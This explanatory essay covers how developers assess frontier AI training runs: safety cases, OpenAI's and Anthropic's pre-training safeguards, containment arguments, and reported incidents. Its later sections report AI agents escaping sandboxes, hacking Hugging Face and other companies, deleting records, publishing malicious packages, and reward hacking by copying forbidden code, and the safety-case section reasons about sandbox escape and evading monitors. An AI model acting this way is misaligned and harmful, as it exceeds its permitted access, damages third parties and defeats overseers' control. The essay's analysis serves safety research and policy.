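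The method has some promise as a warning that takes little effort to produce. Even the Reagan forecast, which was far too low, would have given a developer reason to look more closely at data that had passed every other check. But in these tests every example in a dataset carried the hidden bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of normal and biased examples would be harder, and they haven't tested one.

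The results provide little evidence about pre-training. The method requires a model that already understands the data, and before pre-training the new model's weights are random. The developer could use its previous model as a stand-in, but would have to assume that both models respond to the data in the same way. A single average is also a much cruder summary of trillions of words on many subjects than of the 8,747 similar examples in the Reagan dataset. The method is also hard to apply before reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at the tasks, which do not exist until the run is under way. For now, the method is suited to supervised fine-tuning, the stage it was tested on.

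### How a safety case is built

After inspecting all of this, a developer still has to decide whether the findings justify starting the run. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that other people can challenge it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as applying only to a particular context, so a developer cannot simply reuse one from an earlier run. Safety cases come from older industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share them.

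A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false. For a hypothetical reinforcement learning run, the claim might be that the model will not do serious damage to any computer system outside its training environment. The developer then explains why this claim follows from smaller ones. In this case, the model could do such damage only if it broke out of its sandbox and nobody stopped it in time. The developer has to give evidence for each smaller claim and state the assumptions the evidence depends on.

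| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox will hold | Specialists and a current model tried to break out for four weeks, and engineers repaired every flaw they found | The new model will not be much better at finding flaws |
| The monitor will notice an escape | It caught 95 of 100 staged escapes | Real escapes will resemble staged ones |
| Staff will stop the run in time | They took at most ten minutes in drills | The model cannot do serious damage in ten minutes |

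The assumptions often matter more than the evidence. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model escapes its sandbox during the run at 1 in 50, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20. If these failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 1,000. But a model skilled enough to find a flaw in the sandbox may also know how to avoid attention. If the monitor misses half of the escapes by such a model, the same test results imply a chance of 1 in 100, which is ten times higher.

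Writing the assumptions down also lets staff see when the case no longer holds. If engineers add tasks that need internet access halfway through the run, the evidence about a sealed sandbox no longer applies, and someone has to make the case again.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because models become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

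The guidelines concern reinforcement learning runs and don't tell a developer how to decide whether to begin pre-training. But they apply earlier in development than OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), whose risk assessments cover models OpenAI has released and some it uses internally.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines the technical part of the documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, OpenAI wants both automated and human review of the datasets, and adjustments to the graders. AI agents find and repair faulty reinforcement learning tasks to prevent reward hacking. The developer also tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour in response. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are a reason for caution about relying on dataset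 review, since their datasets passed both kinds of review, although they had built them to do so.

For containment, OpenAI asks for several layers of protection around both the sandbox and the research computers that run it, with specialists continually trying to break in or out. The developer should keep records that nobody can alter of what its agents do in training, testing and internal use. Monitoring should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, even if that means some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline, the affected run pauses automatically.

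Once the training team has written its case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. This is a sensible precaution, because people who have spent months preparing a run are badly placed to notice what they have overlooked. How well it works depends on how much time and access the dissenter has, and on whether dissenting harms their career.

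The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, so two leaders who want to proceed cannot overrule a head of safety who does not, as they could under a majority vote. The veto helps only if someone is willing to use it. The paper gives no level of risk at which a leader would be obliged to refuse, so two leaders could read the same case and reasonably disagree about whether it was good enough.

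The leaders of a training run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this so that training teams have their own reason to care about safety. This could also tempt a leader to describe an incident as minor, which makes the unalterable records and outside scrutiny more important. Internal oversight bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to verify it. The developer should have a plan ready for pausing every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw.

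After a serious incident, researchers try to find the cause by experiment, for example by repeating part of the training with one element removed or by sampling the model's behaviour again from the same starting point. Employees can ask for the original records and for samples from the misaligned model. OpenAI says it will tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model has been used for. If it wrote training data or graded another model's work, its faults may have spread to models that have never had an incident.

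OpenAI published these early guidelines the same day it announced a pause in training. It was still putting them into practice at the time and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

### Anthropic's delayed pre-training

Two months later, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes his explanation in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted to improve its alignment work and the protection of its weights. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

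Security is a more straightforward reason than alignment to delay pre-training, because the run will produce weights worth stealing. A company could keep improving its post-training methods during pre-training, so a delay helps alignment most if the company wants to change the pre-training data, or if the run would occupy the people who would otherwise work on alignment.

Anthropic seems to have been short of people. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

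Anthropic has not published a standard that it must meet before it starts training. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but neither Rojas nor ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports any security level or test result that would determine whether that progress is sufficient. If pre-training begins in January, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic has reached its higher standard or has decided it can't wait any longer.

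Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and be using its computers for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company had made other sacrifices, such as moving its researchers, and a third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Records of how the company planned to use its chips in November and December, and how it used them, would be much better evidence than either argument.

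### How much six weeks buys

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. ABC News reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve then. Investors did not seem worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

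The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will do very little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's modelling gives a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. He considers this a slight underestimate. The group expects a larger effect from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research, if the company keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

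The figure is low mainly because research continues during the delay. If staff and their AI systems keep finding better training methods in December, the run that starts in January can use them and will produce a better model than the November run would have.

Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose most of six weeks on its next model, and lose sales as a result, while the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changes. The estimated number of days is also open to reasonable dispute, because it comes from a very uncertain model of AI progress.

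More importantly, Lifland's figure measures only the delay to capabilities. If Anthropic uses the time to fix a security flaw that someone would have used to steal the weights, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives on the same day. Nobody outside the company has estimated that benefit, and doing so would be hard without a published standard. The estimate of 2 to 3 days therefore suggests that the delay gives society little extra time to prepare, but it isn't enough to judge whether Anthropic was right to wait.

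### Insiders as judges

At both companies, the people who decide whether a run is safe enough are employees of the company that wants to do it. In September, Amodei conceded a similar point about Anthropic's safety reports, which are hundreds of pages long. In a passage Ball quotes, he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A safety case has the same weakness, because its authors choose which arguments to make and which tests to describe.

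OpenAI's written dissent is meant to correct for this, but it relies on employees feeling free to disagree. By October 4, less than a week after OpenAI published its guidelines, the press had reported that it had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead its safety cases programme. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of a leak to the press. They write that staff had previously been able to raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They are not neutral, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals. Even so, an employee deciding how bluntly to criticise a vice-president's training run would probably have the dismissals in mind.

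David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned at about the same time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its safeguards after finding problems, and that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. The September guidelines partly address this by requiring an argument before the run. They still allow plenty of trial and error, because much of the evidence in any such argument will come from earlier failures. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

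Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the dismissals as evidence against self-policing in general. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same case against Anthropic. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market listing. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators to work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, which Amodei has compared to banking supervision. Karpf objects that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish banks.

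This is a strong objection to relying on invited evaluators alone. They can't make a company delay a training run, but if they are free to publish what they find, they can still make it harder for the company to mislead the public about its readiness.

The companies mainly reply that competition limits what any of them can do alone. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies had already made this point in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI makes the same argument, according to an AI-assisted summary, ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can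 monitor the model, but OpenAI has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also defends the assumption behind Anthropic's approach, which is that the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers work, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Amodei's assumption the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If he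 is right, a company with secure weights, a sealed sandbox and an honest dissenter could still not be ready to train its next model, because nobody yet knows how to align it.

Lifland, who has a similar worry, thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent arguments over whether a particular run is safe, and that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. His group would therefore rather limit the computation companies may use for AI research than let them proceed whenever their safety cases are good enough. Such a limit is easier to verify because inspectors can measure computation without having to judge an argument. But it treats careful and careless developers alike, and complying with it would not show whether a developer's sandbox was sealed.

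## Why a valuable model may resist full assessment in advance

A developer with careful forecasts and a well-tested sandbox may still be unable to tell whether its next model will be safe, partly because developers train new models to gain new capabilities. If the next model could do only what the last one did, the developer could assess it fairly well before training, but would have much less commercial reason to train it.

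### An argument in four premises

Parts of this argument date back to at least 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* warned that the abilities of general-purpose models change in unexpected ways as the models grow. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) explained that developers build them anyway because the loss falls predictably and bigger models tend to be more useful, which makes the investment look fairly safe. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) comes closest to the whole argument, describing a lab that trains a model beyond the current frontier as "buying a mystery box". The lab can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can say little about what they will be or how to prepare to release them responsibly.

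Together, these points make an argument with four premises:

1. Much of a new frontier model's value lies in abilities that its predecessors lacked.
2. Before training, a developer can only forecast those abilities.
3. Forecasts are least reliable for new abilities and for how a model will use them.
4. The same abilities carry much of the risk.

If all four are true, a developer cannot fully assess the models most worth training until it has trained them. A full assessment here establishes what a model will be able to do, and what it will tend to do, well enough to judge every serious risk.

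The second premise is true almost by definition before pre-training. It is weaker before a reinforcement learning run, because the developer can briefly fine-tune the existing model to get an idea of what the run will add. The other premises need more examination.

### How much of the value is new

Bowman's account of three early OpenAI models with very similar designs supports the first premise. The original GPT could do simple text labelling but could not generally write coherently, while GPT-2 wrote reasonably well. GPT-3, which took about 20,000 times as much computation as the original, was useful for a wide range of tasks, and few people would have paid for it if it could only label text.

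The clearest exception is a model that is valuable because it is cheaper to run. Suppose a developer wants to match its current model at a tenth of the running cost. It can measure the relevant abilities in the model it already has. The risk still changes, because an attacker with a fixed budget can make ten times as many attempts. If each attempted break-in has an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%. But the developer can calculate this increase before training, so it can assess the new model in advance, provided that training produces the model it planned.

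Reliability is less clear-cut, because small gains per step can enable a model to complete long tasks. A customer who wants a model to do a week of bookkeeping without a mistake needs it to have much the same persistence that a long cyberattack requires. A more reliable model has no new abilities only if its gains are limited to short tasks that the earlier model could already do, such as reading an invoice.

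At the other extreme, a developer may want a model to make discoveries that nobody can specify, such as an unknown treatment for a disease. Anyone who could describe the treatment precisely enough would already have discovered it. The developer can still define success in advance and test any treatment the model proposes. But it can't list everything else the model could find, which might include a new poison.

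A developer may also foresee a gain without knowing exactly what it will consist of. 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智，全人类都要刹车了*, a Chinese report on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, says that OpenAI expected a little more computation to bring another leap in frontier mathematics, but chose to keep the computation for automated alignment research. OpenAI evidently had a forecast good enough to act on, though it presumably did not know which theorems would result.

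### Surprises, useful and dangerous

Forecasters have mispredicted scores even on tests that already existed. Bowman describes a contest in the summer of 2021 in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted the best scores on two tests over the next four years. One year later, the best scores were well above the consensus forecast for 2024. GPT-3's ability to solve hard problems by writing out its reasoning was a bigger surprise, since people discovered it only several months after the model's broad public release.

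*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports, from experiments with small models, that a model can suddenly acquire an ability at a random point in training.

*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) suggests a limit to these surprises. If a model learns by predicting human writing, we might expect it not to develop abilities unknown to humans. An evaluator could then list human abilities and prepare for all of them. However, part of the reasoning was that language models do not learn by trial and error, and with reinforcement learning they now do. Even within this limit, the list would not help much, because human abilities include designing weapons and robbing banks, and the evaluator needs to know which of them the next model will have.

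How a model will use its abilities is harder still to forecast. According to 华尔街见闻, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but violated their other principles to get the answer to a test problem. Even perfect foreknowledge of their hacking skill would not have been enough to predict that combination. *An Alien Mind* (2026), the essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki behind the Chinese report, describes AI as an intellect that people do not fully understand.

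OpenAI's Astra is a good example of the fourth premise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concluded that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Both a bank testing its defences and a criminal planning to rob it would pay for this ability. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach this level, and confirmed that it had by running more evaluations of the model itself.

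But value and risk do not always go together. Better translation is valuable and carries little risk of catastrophe, and a developer can leave detailed material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data without most customers noticing. The argument is weaker where a developer can separate the dangerous ability from the valuable ones, and strongest for general skill at reasoning and long tasks, which helps with almost everything, including most kinds of harm.

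### Bounding harm without predicting behaviour

Even if the argument is sound, a developer may not need a full assessment. It can assume the worst about its next model and build containment that would hold anyway, just as a zookeeper does not have to predict what a tiger will do if the fence is higher than any tiger can jump.

Let c stand for a set of abilities that the model might turn out to have, and p(c) for the probability that it has them. H(c, k) is the harm we would expect from such a model under containment k. The expected harm overall is an average, so it cannot be greater than the worst case:

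Σ p(c)·H(c, k) ≤ max H(c, k)

To calculate the left side, the developer needs a probability for every possibility, which it lacks if the third premise is true. The right side requires no probabilities. If the worst case is tolerable, the developer can go ahead without knowing which case it will get.

Here is an invented example, with harm in arbitrary units:

| What the model turns out to be able to do | Harm with internet access | Harm in a sealed sandbox |
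|---|---|---|
| No more than its predecessor | 1 | 0 |
| Break into well-protected networks | 1,000 | 2 |
| Break out of the sandbox as well | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the model could not break out, the sandbox would reduce the worst-case harm from 1,000 to 2, and the developer would not need to worry about how likely the model was to have the hacking ability. If a breakout is possible, the worst case is 1,000 again. If the probability of a breakout is q, the expected harm in the sandbox is at most about 2 + 1,000q, which is 3 if q is 1 in 1,000 and 102 if q is 1 in 10.

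The developer therefore still needs to forecast whether the model could defeat one particular set of defences. This forecast is much narrower than a full assessment because the developer can ignore most of the other things the model might do.

A biology laboratory can handle an unknown sample under strict precautions until someone identifies it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would create a scale for AI modelled on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, with stronger safeguards for riskier models. Before a model exists, someone would have to choose its level from the plans or assume a high one.

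California legislators tried to combine prediction and containment in SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The original bill would have required developers to determine before training whether they could make a "positive safety determination". The April text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), instead let developers determine whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". A model could qualify if the developer showed that it would be weaker than an existing model without hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer could still train it. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explains that the developer would then have to protect the weights, be able to shut the model down during training, and write a safety protocol.

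Opponents nevertheless said the bill demanded the impossible. The industry group Chamber of Progress objected, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they had begun to test it. That fairly described the exemption, but developers could take the other route. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* accepts that nobody could guarantee the safety of every possible use of a model, but denies that the bill required this. A California State Assembly analysis describes a later version that relied less on prediction. It required governance programmes before training, and risk assessments after training but before anyone used or released the model. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

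### Chess, pinball and the limits of containment

Someone can predict an outcome without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. Arbital, a reference site written largely by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this idea *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move. They still knew that it would try to win, and an observer who knew how strong it was could expect it to succeed.

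Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary chess program that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities an observer would give to Deep Blue's moves. Suppose the observer has no idea what Deep Blue will do and gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but probably better than it looks if Deep Blue did.

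Knowing that a system will succeed, but not how, is reassuring only if we know what it is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's programmers knew it was trying to win at chess because they wrote the rule by which it chose its moves. Nobody writes such a rule for a frontier model, whose aims, insofar as it has any, come from training. If a model were trying to escape and were better at computer security than the people who built its sandbox, we should expect it to succeed even if we couldn't see how. Evaluators who suspect that a model is trying to escape should treat an action they can't explain as a warning sign.

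A pinball, by contrast, is unpredictable because nobody can aim it perfectly and each bounce magnifies the error. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* illustrates this by following two slightly different paths through a collision with a round disk. If each bounce multiplied the gap between the paths by ten, an error of a millionth of a millimetre would grow to a centimetre after seven bounces. Anyone can still predict that the ball will stay on the table, because the walls block every path off it.

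Containment works well against surprises that no one intends, including many of the things that go wrong in training, such as an agent deleting files by mistake. It is less reliable against a system that searches for gaps, as a model may learn to do through reward hacking.

Containment is also harder to maintain once people start using the model. Arbital notes that a smarter player may still be predictable in a very simple, closed domain, where people may already know the best play. Noughts and crosses is an example. A developer can make a model's surroundings more like this, for example by letting it produce only mathematical proofs that a separate program checks. But most customers want a model that can send emails and change files. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that even if we could predict that a superintelligence would achieve its goals, we could not predict the side effects.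 Every new permission adds ways for side effects to occur, so a bound that holds during training may be weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

A model's output can cause problems even if the model never leaves its sandbox. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the chess example to agents that build other agents. If a contained model writes code or training data for its successor, its influence leaves the sandbox when engineers use that work.

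### Judging the model first or holding off training

Some people conclude from all this that judgement should wait until the model exists. Others conclude that developers should not train it yet.

In Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley calls the bill "likely naive" about what anyone can do before a model exists. He proposes stopping people from using models for purposes nobody has validated, without criminalising the researcher who created the model.

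The best argument for waiting is that people learn which precautions they need by testing. A California State Assembly analysis quotes a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. A developer that cancels a training run because it fears the model will be good at hacking may lose a model that would have been mediocre at hacking and excellent at finding medicines, and it will never learn that it was wrong. Amodei also expects well-made models to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

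But a rule about use doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights, or a model from causing harm during training. It also relies on the assumption that people can assess the model once they have it. An OpenAI researcher disputes this assumption in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, arguing that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal "almost nothing new" about how they would behave if people could not control them. If so, a developer that waits for better evidence of a model's propensities may never get it. The objection is weaker for capabilities, because a model that completes a difficult attack in a test has shown that it can.

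Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes the best case for holding off. He argues that safety research takes time, and that if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, humanity could end. He thinks it is reasonable to require a company taking that kind of risk to produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the company meets clear standards. The warning in the Assembly analysis also supports him, because it adds that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in capabilities.

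Pachocki wants a slowdown rather than a halt. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports Pachocki's view that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. He published it on the day OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

The main difficulty with "not yet" is saying what would have to change. If nobody can ever fully assess a valuable model in advance, requiring a full assessment amounts to a permanent ban. Waiting is useful only if people use the time to make progress, such as by strengthening containment or finding better ways to read a model's internal workings. Carlsmith seems aware of this. He wants society to have the option of stopping, which he calls "building the brakes", but he disagrees with those who would abandon technical safety research to campaign for restraint.

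Another objection is that a less careful rival will train the model anyway. Carlsmith replies with an invented example of two countries that could race to build superintelligence. If you lead one of them, the chance of extinction is 60% if the rival builds it first, 50% if you do, and 10% if neither of you rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival is certain to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival would hold back. So both countries may be willing to hold back as long as each expects the other to. Carlsmith admits that this fails if one of them does not believe in the danger, and that restraint can have serious downsides, such as concentrating power or giving ground to authoritarian governments.

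Which side is right depends on q, the chance of a breakout in the earlier example, and not on unpredictability alone. If the containment would hold against the most capable model that a run could plausibly produce, training the model and judging it afterwards makes sense, because the developer risks little and learns a great deal. If the containment might not hold, the developer could get the evidence only after the damage is done. A developer can keep q lower by making each model only a modest advance on one it has already contained, although this takes more steps and more rounds of testing.

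### New uses after training

Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers may not know most of a model's abilities even after training, because some of them appear only when someone enters the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic they liked. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* concludes that it is hard to be sure a model cannot do a given task, because a small change in wording can make a large difference to its performance and nobody can try every wording.

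New tools can also make an old model more capable. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* notes that a model might use later models as tools. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says the company's tests account for tools "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The review scored the framework only 25% for how it handles such improvements and called for more detail, particularly on reasoning models, which often become more capable when the user pays for more computation.

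These problems cast doubt on the assumption that a model probably cannot do harm with a capability it has not shown in tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds this assumption in many safety cases. Anyone who tested GPT-3 at its release without asking it to write out its reasoning would have underestimated it.

No stage of development allows "full" assessment, so an argument that demands it would count against evaluations after training as well as before. Evaluators can still learn much more once the model is trained. An evaluator who suspects that a finished model can write a certain kind of malware can test it that afternoon, and again when a new tool comes out, but can do neither before training. A more sensible standard is whether the evidence is good enough for the next step, which may be as small as letting ten employees use the model.

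### Comparisons with medicine and aviation

Medicine is the best precedent for making something first and judging it later. Chemists cannot reliably predict what a new molecule will do in the human body, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Chemists make new molecules anyway, and researchers test them on cells and animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds and often thousands of patients. Bad results at any stage can end the process.

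This is safe largely because a drug does nothing until someone takes it. A model can do harm before its release, for example by breaking into a network whose owners, unlike the volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to the risk.

The statistics of drug trials do not apply well to AI models either. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, doctors can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. This works if the patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. The same calculation would be misleading for 3,000 harmless test conversations with a model, because attackers look for the rare inputs that make it fail. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

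Stanley's proposal resembles the way regulators approve a drug for a particular disease. It would suit a model that only reads X-rays. A general-purpose model has no such defined set of uses, and much of its value comes from uses that customers think of later.

Aviation is a better precedent for advance assessment. Engineers can calculate the forces on a wing before anyone builds it, and the manufacturer and regulator agree early which requirements the design must meet. Later, the manufacturer typically bends a real wing to one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, mainly to confirm the calculations. AI developers have no equivalent theory. According to 华尔街见闻's summary, Pachocki thinks people grow AI rather than build it. A developer could write a safety case as long as an airliner's, as Carlsmith would like, and still lack the science to support it.

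Airlines buy a new airliner mainly to fly familiar routes with less fuel, so the regulator knows roughly what it will do and which questions to ask. In this respect it is like the cheaper model to which the argument does not apply. But a product's similarity to an earlier one can still mislead. Boeing presented the 737 MAX as an update of an older airliner, and US regulators certified it without fully understanding its new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An AI developer could make the same mistake by approving a model with little scrutiny because it is supposed to be only a cheaper version of the last one.

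## Harm that can occur before the finished model is evaluated

In January 2025, METR argued that models could be dangerous before their release, mainly by comparing AI development with other fields. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens and companies that develop nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted AI developers to do the same. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed real cases of models breaking into other organisations' computers during safety tests.

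### Trouble during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives an unfinished model tools and a huge number of tasks, some of which turn out to be impossible. OpenAI's technical report on its July incident describes a training run on May 8 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent had no internet access and could not open the files. After working on the problem for a long time, the agent tried to break into one of OpenAI's internal services to reach the internet. It failed, but other agents had succeeded by May 26. The same day, agents in another research job used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online to create a repository on that company's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July attack.

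Training can make such behaviour more common. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to read the original, copied it and earned a high score, which reinforced the cheating. When OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to the model behind the July attack, it found that as training went on, agents probed off-limits systems more often and shared more data with each other without permission.

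Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes something similar on a small scale. A review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In a run of a million episodes, that would be about 500 attempts and 100 successes. In the successful cases reviewers saw, the model used the internet only to finish its task, usually by downloading data that gave it a shortcut. But if its task had led it to someone else's server, a hundred successes would have been enough to do damage.

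### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of dangerous capabilities in which agents have to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of text (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part.

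OpenAI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The tests also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and without its chain-of-thought monitors.

On July 8, agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and obtained credentials for the company's cloud and messaging systems. They also misused accounts and software belonging to customers of two other companies. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. OpenAI noticed the activity on July 19, three days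 after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most had already worked out how to produce the hidden text, so they were not looking for answers. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the text, and hoped to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

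OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is therefore the only source for what happened in training in May and June.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three more. Anthropic found a fourth in August and described all four in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

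| Model | What it did | How it reasoned about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
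| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, and later realised its mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |

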